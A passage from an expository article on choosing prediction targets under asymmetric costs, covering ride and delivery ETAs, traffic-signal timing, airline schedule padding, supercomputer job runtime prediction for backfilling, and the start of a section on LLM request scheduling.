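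| $\omega=0.25$ | 39.3 (0.75 quantile) | 37.7 | 38.6 (0.75 expectile) |

Changing $\omega$ moves the prediction by 6 to 9 minutes here, while changing $\delta$ moves it by less than 3.

Hu and colleagues say that fares should be based on the mean travel time. If a company charges for predicted minutes, predicting the mean makes the minutes charged equal the minutes driven over many trips, whereas the 0.75 quantile in the table would overcharge by about 21 per cent. For pickup and arrival times shown to users, they suggest quantiles or expectiles, because a late car does more harm than an early one. For deliveries, they looked at the 95th percentile of the absolute error as well as the MAE, because extreme errors upset customers most.

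The paper presents the loss as a way to meet these goals, but a model trained with one pair of parameters gives only one number per trip. Uber would need different values of $\omega$ for fares and arrival times, or a model that predicts several features of the distribution. The paper doesn't give the values of $\omega$ and $\delta$ that Uber used.

The training data contained about 1.4 billion requests from September 2021. On later requests, the network's MAE was 7.8 per cent lower than the routing engine's, while the MAE of Uber's previous system, which used boosted trees, was 5.1 per cent lower. For deliveries, the network reduced the 95th percentile of the absolute error by 11.1 per cent but the median absolute error by only 2.3 per cent. In a two-week online test, its MAE was 2.7 per cent lower than the previous system's for rides and 2.9 per cent lower for deliveries.

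These measures don't distinguish underpredictions from overpredictions, so they can't show whether the asymmetric loss reduced underpredictions. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the same network with a symmetric loss.

### When better road forecasts make worse trip forecasts

Uber has since rebuilt the traffic forecasts that its routing engine uses. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) evaluates the new system, DeepETT, using MSE for each road segment and MAE for whole trips. The segment score is MSE because the routing engine needs expected times that it can add up and compare.

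A model's MSE on segments can improve while its MAE on whole trips gets worse. One reason is that the segment means add up to the trip's mean, while MAE rewards predicting the trip's median. Small systematic errors can matter more, because they add up over a trip while random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a trip has 100 segments with independent errors, and the trip errors are roughly normal. A model whose errors average zero, with a segment MSE of 26 square seconds, has a trip MAE of about 41 seconds. A model with a segment MSE of 25 that predicts each segment one second too short on average has a trip MAE of about 101 seconds.

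Uber had a problem of this kind when its engineers used DeepETT's forecasts to retrain the models that produce riders' arrival times. The arrival times became less accurate. The relation between predicted and actual segment times kept drifting in the week after each retraining, by amounts that varied with city and time of day. The engineers fixed this by continually comparing recent forecasts with observed times and correcting the difference.

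In a worldwide randomised test, DeepETT improved arrival-time accuracy on long trips by 6 per cent. Uber estimates the gain is worth $100 million a year in gross bookings, the total that customers pay. That figure reflects better traffic forecasts as a whole, so we can't tell from it what either score contributed.

### Quoting a delivery time before the order

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, shows customers a delivery time before they order. Lu (2021), in *Improving ETA Prediction Accuracy for Long-tail Events*, explains that if the quoted time is too short, the food comes late and the customer may stop using the service. If it is too long, the customer may not order at all. A lost order has no actual delivery time to compare with the quote, so the most expensive overpredictions never appear in the company's error statistics.

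Some evidence suggests that lateness matters more than earliness once a customer has ordered. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024) reviews a study of two months of orders on a Chinese platform, in which late meals reduced satisfaction much more than early ones increased it. The review also describes work in which showing predicted arrival times reduced delays but could discourage people from ordering.

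DoorDash replaced quantile loss with asymmetric squared error. Under squared error, one delivery that is 30 minutes late counts as much as nine that are 10 minutes late, compared with three under quantile loss. With either loss, the company has to state how many times worse a late delivery is than an early one, although Lu describes this as a result of the switch.

In a randomised experiment, DoorDash's new model improved accuracy on unusually long deliveries by 10 per cent without changing the average quote. The unchanged average matters because any company can reduce lateness by quoting longer times. But the model also had new inputs, such as recent delivery times at the same restaurant, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss. DoorDash mainly measured success by the share of orders that arrived within a margin on either side of the quote. The prediction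 that maximises this share is different from the one that minimises the training loss.

In *Using Gamma Distribution to Improve Long-Tail Event Predictions*, Parekh and Jia (2022) gave more weight in training to past deliveries with rarer durations. They tuned the weights separately for durations above and below the most common one, and report 11 per cent less "20-minute lateness".

Weights that depend on the outcome also change which prediction is best, as Gneiting proved. Suppose a model has no information about an order except the overall distribution of durations. Before tuning, the weights exactly offset how common each duration is, so all durations count equally and the midpoint of the range minimizes the weighted squared error. For the gamma distribution that DoorDash fitted, cut off at three times its mean, the midpoint is 1.5 times the mean. Longer quotes may therefore explain some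 of the reduction in lateness, but Parekh and Jia don't report whether the average quote changed.

DoorDash has since worked on predicting a whole distribution of arrival times. In *Precision in Motion*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explore ways for a new neural network to do this, and report that the network brought a 20 per cent relative improvement in accuracy. With a reliable distribution, DoorDash could quote a high quantile to the customer and use the mean for planning, without training another model. According to Wei, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), DoorDash's operators still have to adjust delivery times by hand when a local event disrupts the model's predictions.

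### One traffic light, two predictions

Some traffic lights can broadcast a signal phase and timing (SPaT) message, which gives the current light for each lane and the time until it changes. A car can use the message to adjust its speed and avoid stopping. The remaining time is uncertain at lights that respond to traffic, because each newly detected vehicle can extend a green light.

Ibrahim, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages*, studied two such intersections in Montgomery County, Maryland. They point out that a driver who expects a green light to last longer than it does may have to brake hard. Overpredicting the length of a red light is less serious, since the driver only approaches more slowly than necessary.

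They charge $c_1$ per second of underprediction and $c_2$ per second of overprediction. If the phase has already lasted $t$ seconds, the best prediction $d^*(t)$ of its total duration satisfies

$$F\bigl(d^*(t)\mid d>t\bigr)=\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}.$$

This is the newsvendor formula, applied to the phases that last longer than $t$. If overpredicting a green is four times as bad as underpredicting it, the driver should receive the 0.2 quantile. For a phase at one of the intersections, the 0.2 quantile was 35 seconds at the start and the mean was 38.1. After 36 seconds, the mean prediction was about 5 more seconds and the 0.2 quantile was 2 more.

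The end of this green is also the end of a red for drivers on the crossing road. Underpredicting is the dangerous mistake for them, because they may arrive at speed while the light is still red. If their penalties for overpredicting and underpredicting are the reverse of the first driver's, they should receive the 0.8 quantile. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest that an intersection might broadcast different predictions of the same phase to different approaches. The message format already has separate fields for the earliest, latest and most likely end of the phase, and for the confidence in the most likely end.

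The two drivers' events are separated by the yellow light and a short all-red period, which together last 5.5 to 6 seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues count this time as part of the green phase, so a prediction for a driver approaching a green would need it subtracted. This correction is larger than the difference between the mean and the 0.2 quantile. They measured prediction errors, not braking or fuel use, and didn't estimate the two costs.

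### Airline schedules as a cost decision

Airlines publish a flight's gate-to-gate duration months in advance. A longer published duration makes a late arrival less likely, but it can raise crew costs and put off passengers who want a short journey. Adding time beyond the average duration is called padding.

*The Impact of Airline Flight Schedules on Flight Delays* (Deshpande and Arikan, 2012) treated the posted time as a newsvendor decision and inferred a cost ratio for each domestic flight by a major US carrier in 2007, much as Olivares and colleagues did for surgery. For a large fraction of flights, the ratio was below 1, which implies that a late arrival cost less than an early one. Full-service airlines put more weight on lateness than low-cost airlines did, and the cheapest flight on a route had a lower planned chance of arriving on time.

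Airlines did not plan for flights to be on time more often when they had more connecting passengers, or when the aircraft's later flights carried more people. When setting schedules, airlines apparently gave little weight to how one delay causes others.

Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, extended the analysis to 43 million flights between 1997 and 2017. In their model, each posted minute costs $c$ whether or not the flight needs it, and each minute of delay costs $l$. Adding a minute saves $l$ only if the flight would have been late, so the best posted time satisfies $l\,(1-F(x))=c$, or

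$$F(x^*)=1-\frac{c}{l}.$$

Over the 21 years, posted durations rose by 8.1 per cent and actual durations by 4.2 per cent. On Delta's route from Albuquerque to Atlanta, the average flight took 170 minutes in 1997 and 174 in 2017, but the posted time rose from 167 minutes to 183. Zhang and colleagues attribute about half of the overall increase in posted time to padding, and nearly all of the extra padding to airlines aiming for a higher chance of being on time.

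By their estimates, posted times were 0.06 standard deviations below the historical mean in 1997 and 0.38 above it in 2017. If durations are normally distributed, the planned chance of finishing within the posted time rose from 48 to 65 per cent, and the implied cost ratio rose from roughly 0.9 to 1.9. Both ratios are somewhat too low because the fitted equation also scales up the historical mean by 1 to 2 per cent.

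The model explains 99.3 per cent of the variation in posted times, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from differences in route length. The standard deviation of posted times across routes is about 79 minutes, so the unexplained 0.7 per cent still amounts to errors of more than 6 minutes, almost as large as the average padding of about 7 minutes in 2017.

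### Does padding mislead passengers or slow the operation?

Critics say that padding lets airlines appear punctual without becoming faster, and the figures partly support them. On the routes that Zhang and colleagues studied, posted times grew by about 4 minutes more than actual times, but the average arrival delay fell only from 11.7 to 11.2 minutes. Flights were leaving later, which used up some of the padding.

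Competition also seems to limit padding. Airlines tended to shorten their posted times when a competitor joined a route and lengthen them when one left. If padding mainly gave passengers the reliability they wanted, one might expect competition to increase padding.

Official US statistics make airlines look even more punctual, because they count a flight as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes late. Arikan calculates in the doctoral dissertation *The impact of airline flight schedules on flight delays* that removing this allowance lowers on-time performance by around 20 to 25 per cent.

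A second objection is that people use whatever time the schedule allows. Crews with 10 spare minutes have less reason to hurry, their longer flights enter the historical record, and planners then schedule even more time. Zhang and colleagues' results show little sign of this in the air, where average flying time rose by only about a minute in 20 years. Time on the ground rose by about 3 minutes per flight. Either spare time in the schedule or congestion could explain that increase, and the data don't separate the two.

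One argument for padding is that some uncertainty is beyond an airline's control, and a passenger with a connection needs a time that the flight will usually meet. *How to Make Flights More Punctual*, a 2023 summary from the Association of American Universities, describes a study of 11 years of US flights by Manchiraju, Deshpande and Sohoni. The study found that operational changes, such as faster boarding, improved punctuality most. Padding came second, and Sohoni calls it a possible "necessary evil".

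Airlines can also use their padding better. Arikan found that one large carrier could have moved scheduled minutes between flights, without adding any, and reduced its total arrival delays in 2007 by about 0.65 per cent. He valued the saving at about $3.7 million a year.

### Keeping the promise apart from the expectation

Both objections are much weaker if a company keeps two times: an expected time, which is its forecast of when something will happen, and a promised time, which it intends to meet with high probability. Parekh and Jia call DoorDash's ETA a promise to the consumer, but elsewhere the term means a forecast.

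If a company plans its own work around the time it promises the customer, it can use up the margin in that promise. Suppose a kitchen expects to finish a meal in 20 minutes and the company allows 25. If the company sends the courier to arrive at 25 minutes, the food waits for 5 minutes and the margin is gone before the journey begins. If the company uses a separate time for planning, the courier can aim for 20 minutes while the customer's promise still includes the margin.

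*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) includes this separation in a simulation of food delivery. The time promised to customers includes a 5-minute buffer. In one version, the company sends couriers 5 minutes before the food is ready, which shortens deliveries by up to 5 minutes. The promised time stays the same, so the time saved reduces lateness. If the company instead shortened every promised time to match, customers would be quoted shorter times but gain little reliability.

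JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, stores each package's required completion time separately from its predicted delivery time. The model in *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time* (Yi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) takes the required time as an input and predicts when the courier will actually deliver the package. Station managers use the predictions to reassign work before a package is late. The company estimates that each late package costs it more than 20 yuan, about $3.

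When each late package has a fixed cost, managers need to know the probability that a package will be late, which they can't get from its expected arrival time alone. Suppose two packages are each predicted to arrive 20 minutes before their deadlines, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 10 minutes for the first package and 30 minutes for the second, the first has a 2 per cent chance of being late and an expected loss of about half a yuan, while the second has a 25 per cent chance and an expected loss of 5 yuan. Yi and colleagues evaluate their model by RMSE and percentage error, neither of which measures the accuracy of these probabilities.

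A company can also publish its uncertainty as a delivery window. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) chooses the window by weighing the costs of arriving before it, arriving after it and making it wider. If these costs are $a_\ell$, $a_u$ and $a_w$ per minute, the best start $\ell$ and end $u$ satisfy

$$F(\ell)=\frac{a_w}{a_\ell},\qquad F(u)=1-\frac{a_w}{a_u}.$$

If each minute of window width costs 1, each minute of arriving before the window costs 5 and each minute of arriving after it costs 10, the window should run from the 0.2 quantile to the 0.9 quantile of the predicted arrival time. If the company ignored the cost of width, its best choice would be an unlimited window, which would always include the arrival time but be useless to the customer.

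## Computing jobs on supercomputers

A supercomputer consists of many connected computers, called nodes, that hundreds or thousands of people share. A user submits each program as a job, requesting a number of nodes and a time limit, and the job waits in a queue. If the job is still running at its limit, the scheduler kills it and the user loses any unsaved work.

To plan the queue, the scheduler also has to predict when jobs will end, and by default it uses the time limit as the predicted runtime. Users choose limits they are almost sure their jobs won't reach, so these predictions are usually far too long. The benefit of replacing the limit with a better prediction depends largely on whether the scheduler also kills jobs that run longer than predicted.

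### How backfilling uses a prediction

Schedulers generally start jobs in order of arrival. When the first job in the queue needs more nodes than are free, backfilling lets later jobs use the free nodes while it waits. The scheduler calculates the earliest time the first job can start and reserves that time for it. A later job can start ahead of its turn if it is predicted to finish before the reserved time, or if it needs only nodes that the first job will leave free. This version of backfilling comes from the EASY scheduler and is the default in most scheduling software.

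Suppose job A has just started on 6 nodes of a 10-node machine and will run for 60 minutes. Job B is first in the queue, needs all 10 nodes and will also run for 60 minutes. Job C is next and needs 4 nodes. With exact predictions, the scheduler reserves the machine for B from minute 60. If C takes 50 minutes, it can run on the 4 free nodes straight away without delaying B. If C takes longer than 60 minutes, it has to wait until B ends at minute 120. The table shows what happens when one prediction is wrong and nobody corrects it.

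| Actual runtime of C | Prediction error | C starts at | B starts at | Average wait of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | C overpredicted, at 90 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 50 | A underpredicted, at 30 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 90 | None | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 90 | C underpredicted, at 50 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 90 | A overpredicted, at 120 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| 240 | None | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 240 | C underpredicted, at 50 | 0 | 240 | 120 |

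Overpredicting C's duration keeps C out of a gap it would have fitted, while underpredicting it lets C start but delays B. By contrast, overpredicting the duration of A, which is already running, lengthens the gap in the scheduler's plan and lets C in, while underpredicting it shortens the gap and keeps C out. Every job waits before it runs, so the same prediction can have one effect while the job waits and the opposite effect while it runs.

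The harm also doesn't always grow with the error. Underpredicting C by 40 minutes halves the average wait, because C starts two hours earlier and B only half an hour later, but underpredicting it by 190 minutes makes the average wait a third longer. A loss function that adds up a penalty for each job's error can't reproduce these effects, though it can push predictions in a direction that usually helps.

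In all of these cases, the jobs run to completion. If the predictions had also served as time limits, the scheduler would have killed each underpredicted job when its predicted time ran out.

### Separating the time limit from the prediction

In 2007, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson asked in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* why schedulers still relied on users' requested times after years of research into better predictions. Those requests were poor predictors of runtime. Among jobs that finished successfully, nearly all ratios of actual to requested time were about equally common. About 90 per cent of jobs also used the same 20 round values, such as one hour, so the scheduler often could not tell which jobs would fit a gap.

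Predictions were hard to use for backfilling because the scheduler would kill any job that ran longer than predicted. An earlier study by Mu'alem and Feitelson had tested a cautious predictor, which added one and a half standard deviations to the average runtime of similar past jobs. It still underpredicted about 20 per cent of jobs, so Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that backfilling with such predictions did not seem feasible.

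Tsafrir and colleagues' solution was to keep the user's request as the time at which the scheduler kills the job and to use a prediction for everything else. Users still get all the time they asked for, so the predictor can be very simple. Theirs averaged the runtimes of the user's last two finished jobs, and used the request instead if the average exceeded the request or the user had no history.

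Replacing the requests with these predictions as much as doubled accuracy but made the schedule much worse, with performance falling by a factor of about ten in the worst case. The problem was jobs that ran longer than predicted. In the example, suppose the scheduler predicts that A will take 30 minutes, but A is still running at minute 30. According to the plan, A's nodes should already be free, so the scheduler sets B's reservation to the present moment. This leaves no gap, and backfilling stops until A ends.

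The scheduler can fix this problem by replacing a prediction as soon as it expires. Tsafrir and colleagues suggest replacing it with the runtime the user requested. If A's owner requested 120 minutes, the scheduler moves B's reservation to minute 120, and the 50-minute version of C can start at minute 30. C ends at minute 80, when B starts, so the average wait is 55 minutes instead of 90.

This arrangement makes overprediction the more serious error. When a job runs past its predicted duration, the scheduler can detect the underprediction and correct its plan. It can't detect that a waiting job's duration was overpredicted until the job has run, and by then the job may have missed several gaps it could have filled.

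### E-Loss and the penalty on overprediction

Gaussier, Glesser and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Backfilling by using Machine Learning to predict Running Times*, looked for loss functions suited to backfilling. They measured schedules by average bounded slowdown. For a job that waits $T_w$ seconds and runs for $T_r$ seconds, this is

$$\max\left(1,\;\frac{T_w+T_r}{\max(10,\,T_r)}\right).$$

An hour's wait gives a one-minute job a slowdown of 61 and a ten-hour job a slowdown of 1.1, so the average depends mostly on how long short jobs wait. The best new scheduler reduced average slowdown by 28 per cent compared with standard EASY backfilling.

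Glesser, Georgiou and Trystram's slides about this work, *Improving Job Scheduling by using Machine Learning*, explain that the team simulated 128 combinations of methods on the job logs of six machines. They chose the best combination by cross-validation, testing on each log the choice made from the others. The winning combination predicts runtimes with a linear regression that keeps learning as jobs finish and is trained on a loss called E-Loss. When a job runs longer than predicted, the scheduler adds a preset amount of time, such as 1, 5, 15 or 30 minutes. It also considers waiting jobs for backfilling from shortest to longest predicted runtime.

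E-Loss penalises overprediction more heavily than underprediction, so it favours shorter predictions than a symmetric loss would. If the penalties were linear and three times as high for overprediction, the best prediction would be the 0.25 quantile. For the lognormal task in the first section, which has a median of 100 minutes, that would be 76 minutes.

Later papers usually assume the opposite, that underprediction is worse. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) includes Gaussier and colleagues' work among approaches it describes as penalizing underprediction far more heavily. Underprediction is worse when the prediction is also the time limit. If the scheduler corrects an expired prediction and lets the job continue, as in the 2015 system, an underprediction does much less harm. An overprediction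 can still keep a short job out of a gap, and it moves the job back in the shortest-first order. Delaying a short job also raises average slowdown, the chosen measure, far more than delaying a long job by the same amount.

The 28 per cent improvement came from using E-Loss, correcting predictions and backfilling the shortest job first, all together. Tsafrir and colleagues had already recommended the last two, so the figure doesn't show how much E-Loss contributed.

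Using another measure of the schedule can reverse the conclusion. In *Backfilling HPC Jobs with a Multimodal-Aware Predictor*, Lamar, Goponenko and colleagues simulated EASY backfilling on four logs with several predictors, including Gaussier and colleagues'. Besides slowdown, they calculated the average time from submission to completion, weighted toward jobs that occupy many nodes for a long time or have waited long. The table shows both measures relative to backfilling with users' requests. Values below 1 are improvements.

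| Log | Gaussier and colleagues: slowdown | Gaussier and colleagues: weighted time | Exact runtimes: slowdown | Exact runtimes: weighted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Waters | 0.24 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Swedish Royal Institute of Technology | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Cornell Theory Center | 0.63 | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | 0.93 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On three of the four logs, Gaussier and colleagues' predictor gave a better slowdown than exact runtimes did, but on all four it gave a worse weighted time than the users' own requests did. We would expect this from the example, because short predictions let small jobs start early and delay the large job at the head of the queue.

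Lamar and colleagues also cite this predictor's low $R^2$ as a sign that accuracy and schedule quality are only loosely related. But their table gives this predictor and Tsafrir and colleagues' two-job average exactly the same $R^2$ on all four logs. That is hardly possible for two such different methods, so at least one set of values is probably wrong. Better evidence comes from a predictor that averages the runtimes of similar past jobs. It had the highest $R^2$ of all the practical methods on every log, yet its weighted time was 10 to 202 per cent higher than that of the users' requests.

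When the same kind of job sometimes ends within minutes and sometimes runs for hours, the average runtime is a bad prediction because it is shorter than all the long runs. Lamar and colleagues therefore propose predicting a high quantile, a runtime that only the longest 2 to 4 per cent of similar past jobs exceeded. Acela takes a similar approach to software upgrades. Lamar and colleagues' gain was small, at most 1.3 per cent on the weighted measures, and no single percentage beat the users' requests on both versions of the measure for every log. On Blue Waters, the 3 per cent setting more than doubled the slowdown.

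### Why exact predictions can produce a worse schedule

In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs*, Kolker-Hicks, Zhang and Dai (2023) replayed a log from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, first with exact runtimes as the predictions and then with random errors added at levels from 5 to 100 per cent. When jobs started in order of arrival, predictions with 20 per cent noise gave a lower average slowdown than exact ones. They report similar results on other logs.

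They explain it by the size of the gap before the first queued job's reservation. A more accurate, shorter prediction for a running job moves that reservation earlier, which leaves less room for other jobs to run first. In the example, overpredicting A by an hour lets the 90-minute version of C start immediately and cuts the average wait from 90 minutes to 45, although it delays B by 30 minutes.

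Tsafrir and colleagues had already examined a similar puzzle. Doubling users' requests improved the schedule, and doubling exact runtimes improved it even more. At first sight, doubling everything should change nothing, because the gap and the jobs that might fill it grow by the same factor. But time that has already passed does not double. Suppose a running job takes $R$ minutes in all and has been running for $t$. With exact predictions, a waiting job of length $L$ fits if

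$$L\le R-t.$$

With every prediction doubled, it fits if $2L\le 2R-t$, or

$$L\le R-\frac{t}{2}.$$

Halfway through a 60-minute job, the real gap is 30 minutes, but the scheduler now admits jobs of up to 45 minutes. The first job in the queue, which holds the reservation, can therefore start up to 15 minutes late, and the newly admitted job may make room for others. Short jobs start earlier by delaying the job with the reservation.

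On this interpretation, the noise compensates for a rule that starts jobs in order of arrival, even though the performance measure improves when short jobs finish early. Tsafrir and colleagues get the same benefit directly by trying the shortest jobs first for backfilling while keeping reservations in order of arrival. Kolker-Hicks and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because shortest-first was the only one of the four queue orders they tested for which exact runtimes gave the best results.

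Shortest-first scheduling can also tolerate large prediction errors, because it mainly uses the order of the predictions. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) simulated running 69,523 jobs from a French computing grid on a single server. Running the job with the shortest predicted time first reduced the average wait by 51 per cent compared with running jobs in order of arrival, even though the predictions accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in runtimes.

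### Using predictions as time limits

Romero-Ugalde and colleagues tried to shorten the time limits, which Tsafrir and colleagues had avoided doing. They used records of about 24 million jobs from Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and about 11 million from Eagle, a machine at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. For each day, they trained neural networks on the previous 30 days and predicted that day's runtimes. The inputs were job descriptions, such as names, users and requested resources.

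The researchers trained all the networks with symmetric losses, either squared error or Huber loss, and selected them by RMSE. Using the networks' predictions, or those of a linear regression, directly as time limits would have killed between 32 and 45 per cent of jobs. A large share of killed jobs is inevitable with such a score. In the lognormal task from the first section, a perfect forecaster who reports the mean would underpredict 42 per cent of the time.

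The table compares several rules for setting the limit. Rules that need a prediction use the combined prediction of the best networks. "Excess" is the requested time that a job did not use.

| Time limit | Fugaku: jobs killed | Fugaku: excess removed | Eagle: jobs killed | Eagle: excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 41.1% | 55.6% | 31.7% | 61.8% |
| 1.5 times the prediction | 20.1% | 63.9% | 20.9% | 68.3% |
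| 80% of the request | 8.1% | 26.1% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| 90% of the request | 3.0% | 13.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Cautious rule | 1.1% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 31.6% |
| Cautious rule with a margin for new jobs | 0.9% | 19.7% | 0.6% | 26.0% |

The cautious rule, called SAFE, has two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the prediction $\hat T$ is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the request $q$, the new limit is $\max(\beta q,\hat T)$. Otherwise the request stands. With the chosen values of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, any prediction that triggers the rule is below half the request, so SAFE simply halves the request when the prediction is less than a tenth of it.

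Under SAFE, a job can therefore be killed only if it runs more than five times its predicted duration. About one job in a hundred did, so the errors have a long tail. If the training data contain no job with the same description, the second version multiplies the prediction by 1.5 before applying the rule. This is sensible because such jobs are harder to predict. On Fugaku, the MAE was 88 minutes for all jobs but 49 minutes for those with a description that appeared in the training data.

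On both machines, the second version of SAFE removed more excess than a flat 10 per cent cut and killed fewer jobs, so the predictions do help. But the caution comes from the rule, because the networks were not trained to penalize underprediction more than overprediction. Romero-Ugalde and colleagues list asymmetric training as future work.

The printed formula for the saving can't have produced these results. It counts a killed job's entire excess as saved, as though the job had received exactly the time it needed. Under that formula, a longer limit could never increase the total saving, but the table shows more excess removed at 1.5 times the prediction than at the prediction itself. According to the accompanying text, killed jobs have to run again with their original limit. The results make sense if the calculation counted these reruns against the saving.

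Even so, the two percentages in each pair don't measure comparable harms. Removing excess requested time helps only by improving how the queue is planned, because a job that finishes early releases its nodes whatever its limit was. A killed job has used its nodes for nothing unless it saved its progress, so a limit that is one minute too short can waste a run of many hours. As with an aircraft engine that reaches its safety limit, most of the harm doesn't grow with the size of the error.

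The study did not simulate the queue, so it cannot show whether the better planning is worth those lost runs. The results with doubled requests give reason to doubt it, because longer limits improved the schedule there. Killing 0.9 per cent of 24 million jobs would mean roughly 200,000 failures in three years. The study kept only jobs that had finished successfully, so every job it counted as killed would have completed under the user's own limit.

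Separating the limit from the prediction would avoid these failures. SAFE is practical because it changes only the requested time, so a computing centre can use it without modifying its scheduler. It is at least far more conservative than some alternatives. *Machine Learning Optimizations of the EASY Backfill Scheduler for HPC Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, describes a model that often underestimated runtimes. Learning how much padding to add raised the job success rate from 36 to 83 per cent, but about one job in six still failed.

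### Weighting errors by resource use

A prediction for a job that occupies a thousand nodes overnight affects the queue more than one for a brief test on a single node, but an ordinary average counts them equally. In *TARE*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined logs from Eagle and from two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, Mira and Intrepid. They found that the 10 per cent of jobs that used the most node time accounted for 81 to 87 per cent of all node time.

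They define the accuracy of a prediction $\hat y_i$ for a job with actual runtime $y_i$ as

$$a_i=\frac{\text{the shorter of } y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i}{\text{the longer of } y_i \text{ and } \hat y_i},$$

which is also how Tsafrir and colleagues measured it. A prediction of twice the actual runtime and a prediction of half of it both score 0.5. The unweighted score is the plain average of $a_i$. The weighted score is a geometric average in which each job counts in proportion to $c_i$, its number of nodes multiplied by its actual runtime:

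$$A_{\text{geo}}=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\lvert\ln(\hat y_i/y_i)\rvert}{\sum_i c_i}\right).$$

Suppose one job runs for 10 minutes on one node and another for 10 hours on 1,000 nodes. A user requests 60 minutes for the first and 12 hours for the second, while a model predicts 10 minutes and 5 hours. The plain average is 0.50 for the user and 0.75 for the model. The weighted score is 0.83 for the user and 0.50 for the model, because the small job gets almost no weight.

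The real logs show the same reversal between users' requests and XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees.

| Log | XGBoost, unweighted | Requests, unweighted | XGBoost, weighted | Requests, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Mira | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Intrepid | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The error measure penalizes overprediction and underprediction by the same ratio equally, so the reversal comes from the weights. The weights also change the best prediction for a given job because they depend on its actual runtime, and Gneiting proved that weighting by an outcome has this effect. Weighting by the number of nodes doesn't change the best prediction, because that number is known in advance.

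Here the best prediction moves from the median to the median of the distribution reweighted by $y$. For the lognormal task in the first section, that is 117 minutes instead of 100, which is also the best prediction under linear costs with a cost ratio of 1.9. If the logarithm of the runtime had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.4, the equivalent cost ratio would be 5.3. The weighted score therefore favours long predictions most when runtimes are least certain, which helps users who habitually ask for too much.

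Users' requests have another advantage on large jobs. In the top tenth of jobs by node time, between 26 and 34 per cent ran longer than requested. A job can't normally run far beyond its limit, so the scheduler probably killed most of these around that point. For such a job, the request is almost perfectly accurate because it determined the runtime. This accuracy is useful for planning the queue, but it doesn't mean that the user knew how long the program needed.

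XGBoost underpredicted 73 to 78 per cent of jobs in this top tenth. Shafin and Ahmed likewise found that their model systematically underpredicted very long jobs, and they recommend asymmetric losses and quantile predictions. Some of this pattern would appear even if every forecast were the correct mean, because both studies grouped jobs by how they turned out. The longest tenth of the lognormal tasks take more than 167 minutes, so a forecaster who correctly gives the mean of 108 minutes every time underpredicts all of them. Grouping jobs by something known beforehand, such as the requested node time, would show whether a model is biased on large jobs.

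Xiao and colleagues did use requested node time (nodes multiplied by time) in their scheduling rule. The tenth of jobs that request the most node time keep the user's runtime estimate, and XGBoost predicts the runtimes of the rest. They replayed four queues from Mira and Intrepid with EASY backfilling, changing only the runtimes used for planning. Compared with using XGBoost for every job, the hybrid rule reduced the mean wait by 8.4 and 7.8 per cent in the two queues for short jobs, and by 2.8 and 0.3 per cent in the two for long jobs. The number of backfilled jobs rose by 50 to 115 per cent, although in some years there were few to begin with.

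This supports treating large jobs differently, but it doesn't show why doing so helps. Xiao and colleagues describe no step that extends a prediction when a job runs past it. If there was none, an underpredicted large job would block backfilling until it ended, as job A did in the example, and using the user's longer request instead would remove the blockage. Extending expired predictions might have achieved much of the same gain with XGBoost alone. Xiao and colleagues also don't report waits when users' requests are used for every job, which is the standard practice a computing centre would be replacing.

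## Requests to language models, where order and memory matter

A server running a large language model handles many requests at once without knowing how long any answer will be. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The length of the answer therefore determines how long the request takes and how much memory it needs. Its memory use grows until the answer ends.

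Li, Wang and Si (2026) describe how a language model handles a request in *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint*. The model first reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for each of its tokens in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows by one token at each step, and the server frees it only when the answer is complete. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 steps and ends up holding about 1,500 tokens in memory.

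Each step can produce a token for every request in the current batch, so running many requests together is more efficient. According to timings that Li and colleagues fitted for one type of GPU, a step takes about 7.8 milliseconds for a single request with 1,000 stored tokens and 9.9 milliseconds for 50 such requests. A server that reserves too much memory for each request runs fewer together and loses much of this advantage.

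The scheduler has to decide which waiting requests go first and how many can run together without filling the memory. Ordering the requests only requires predicting which answers will be shorter than others, while fitting them in memory requires predicting the number of tokens. A score that suits one decision can therefore be misleading for the other.

### Which request goes first

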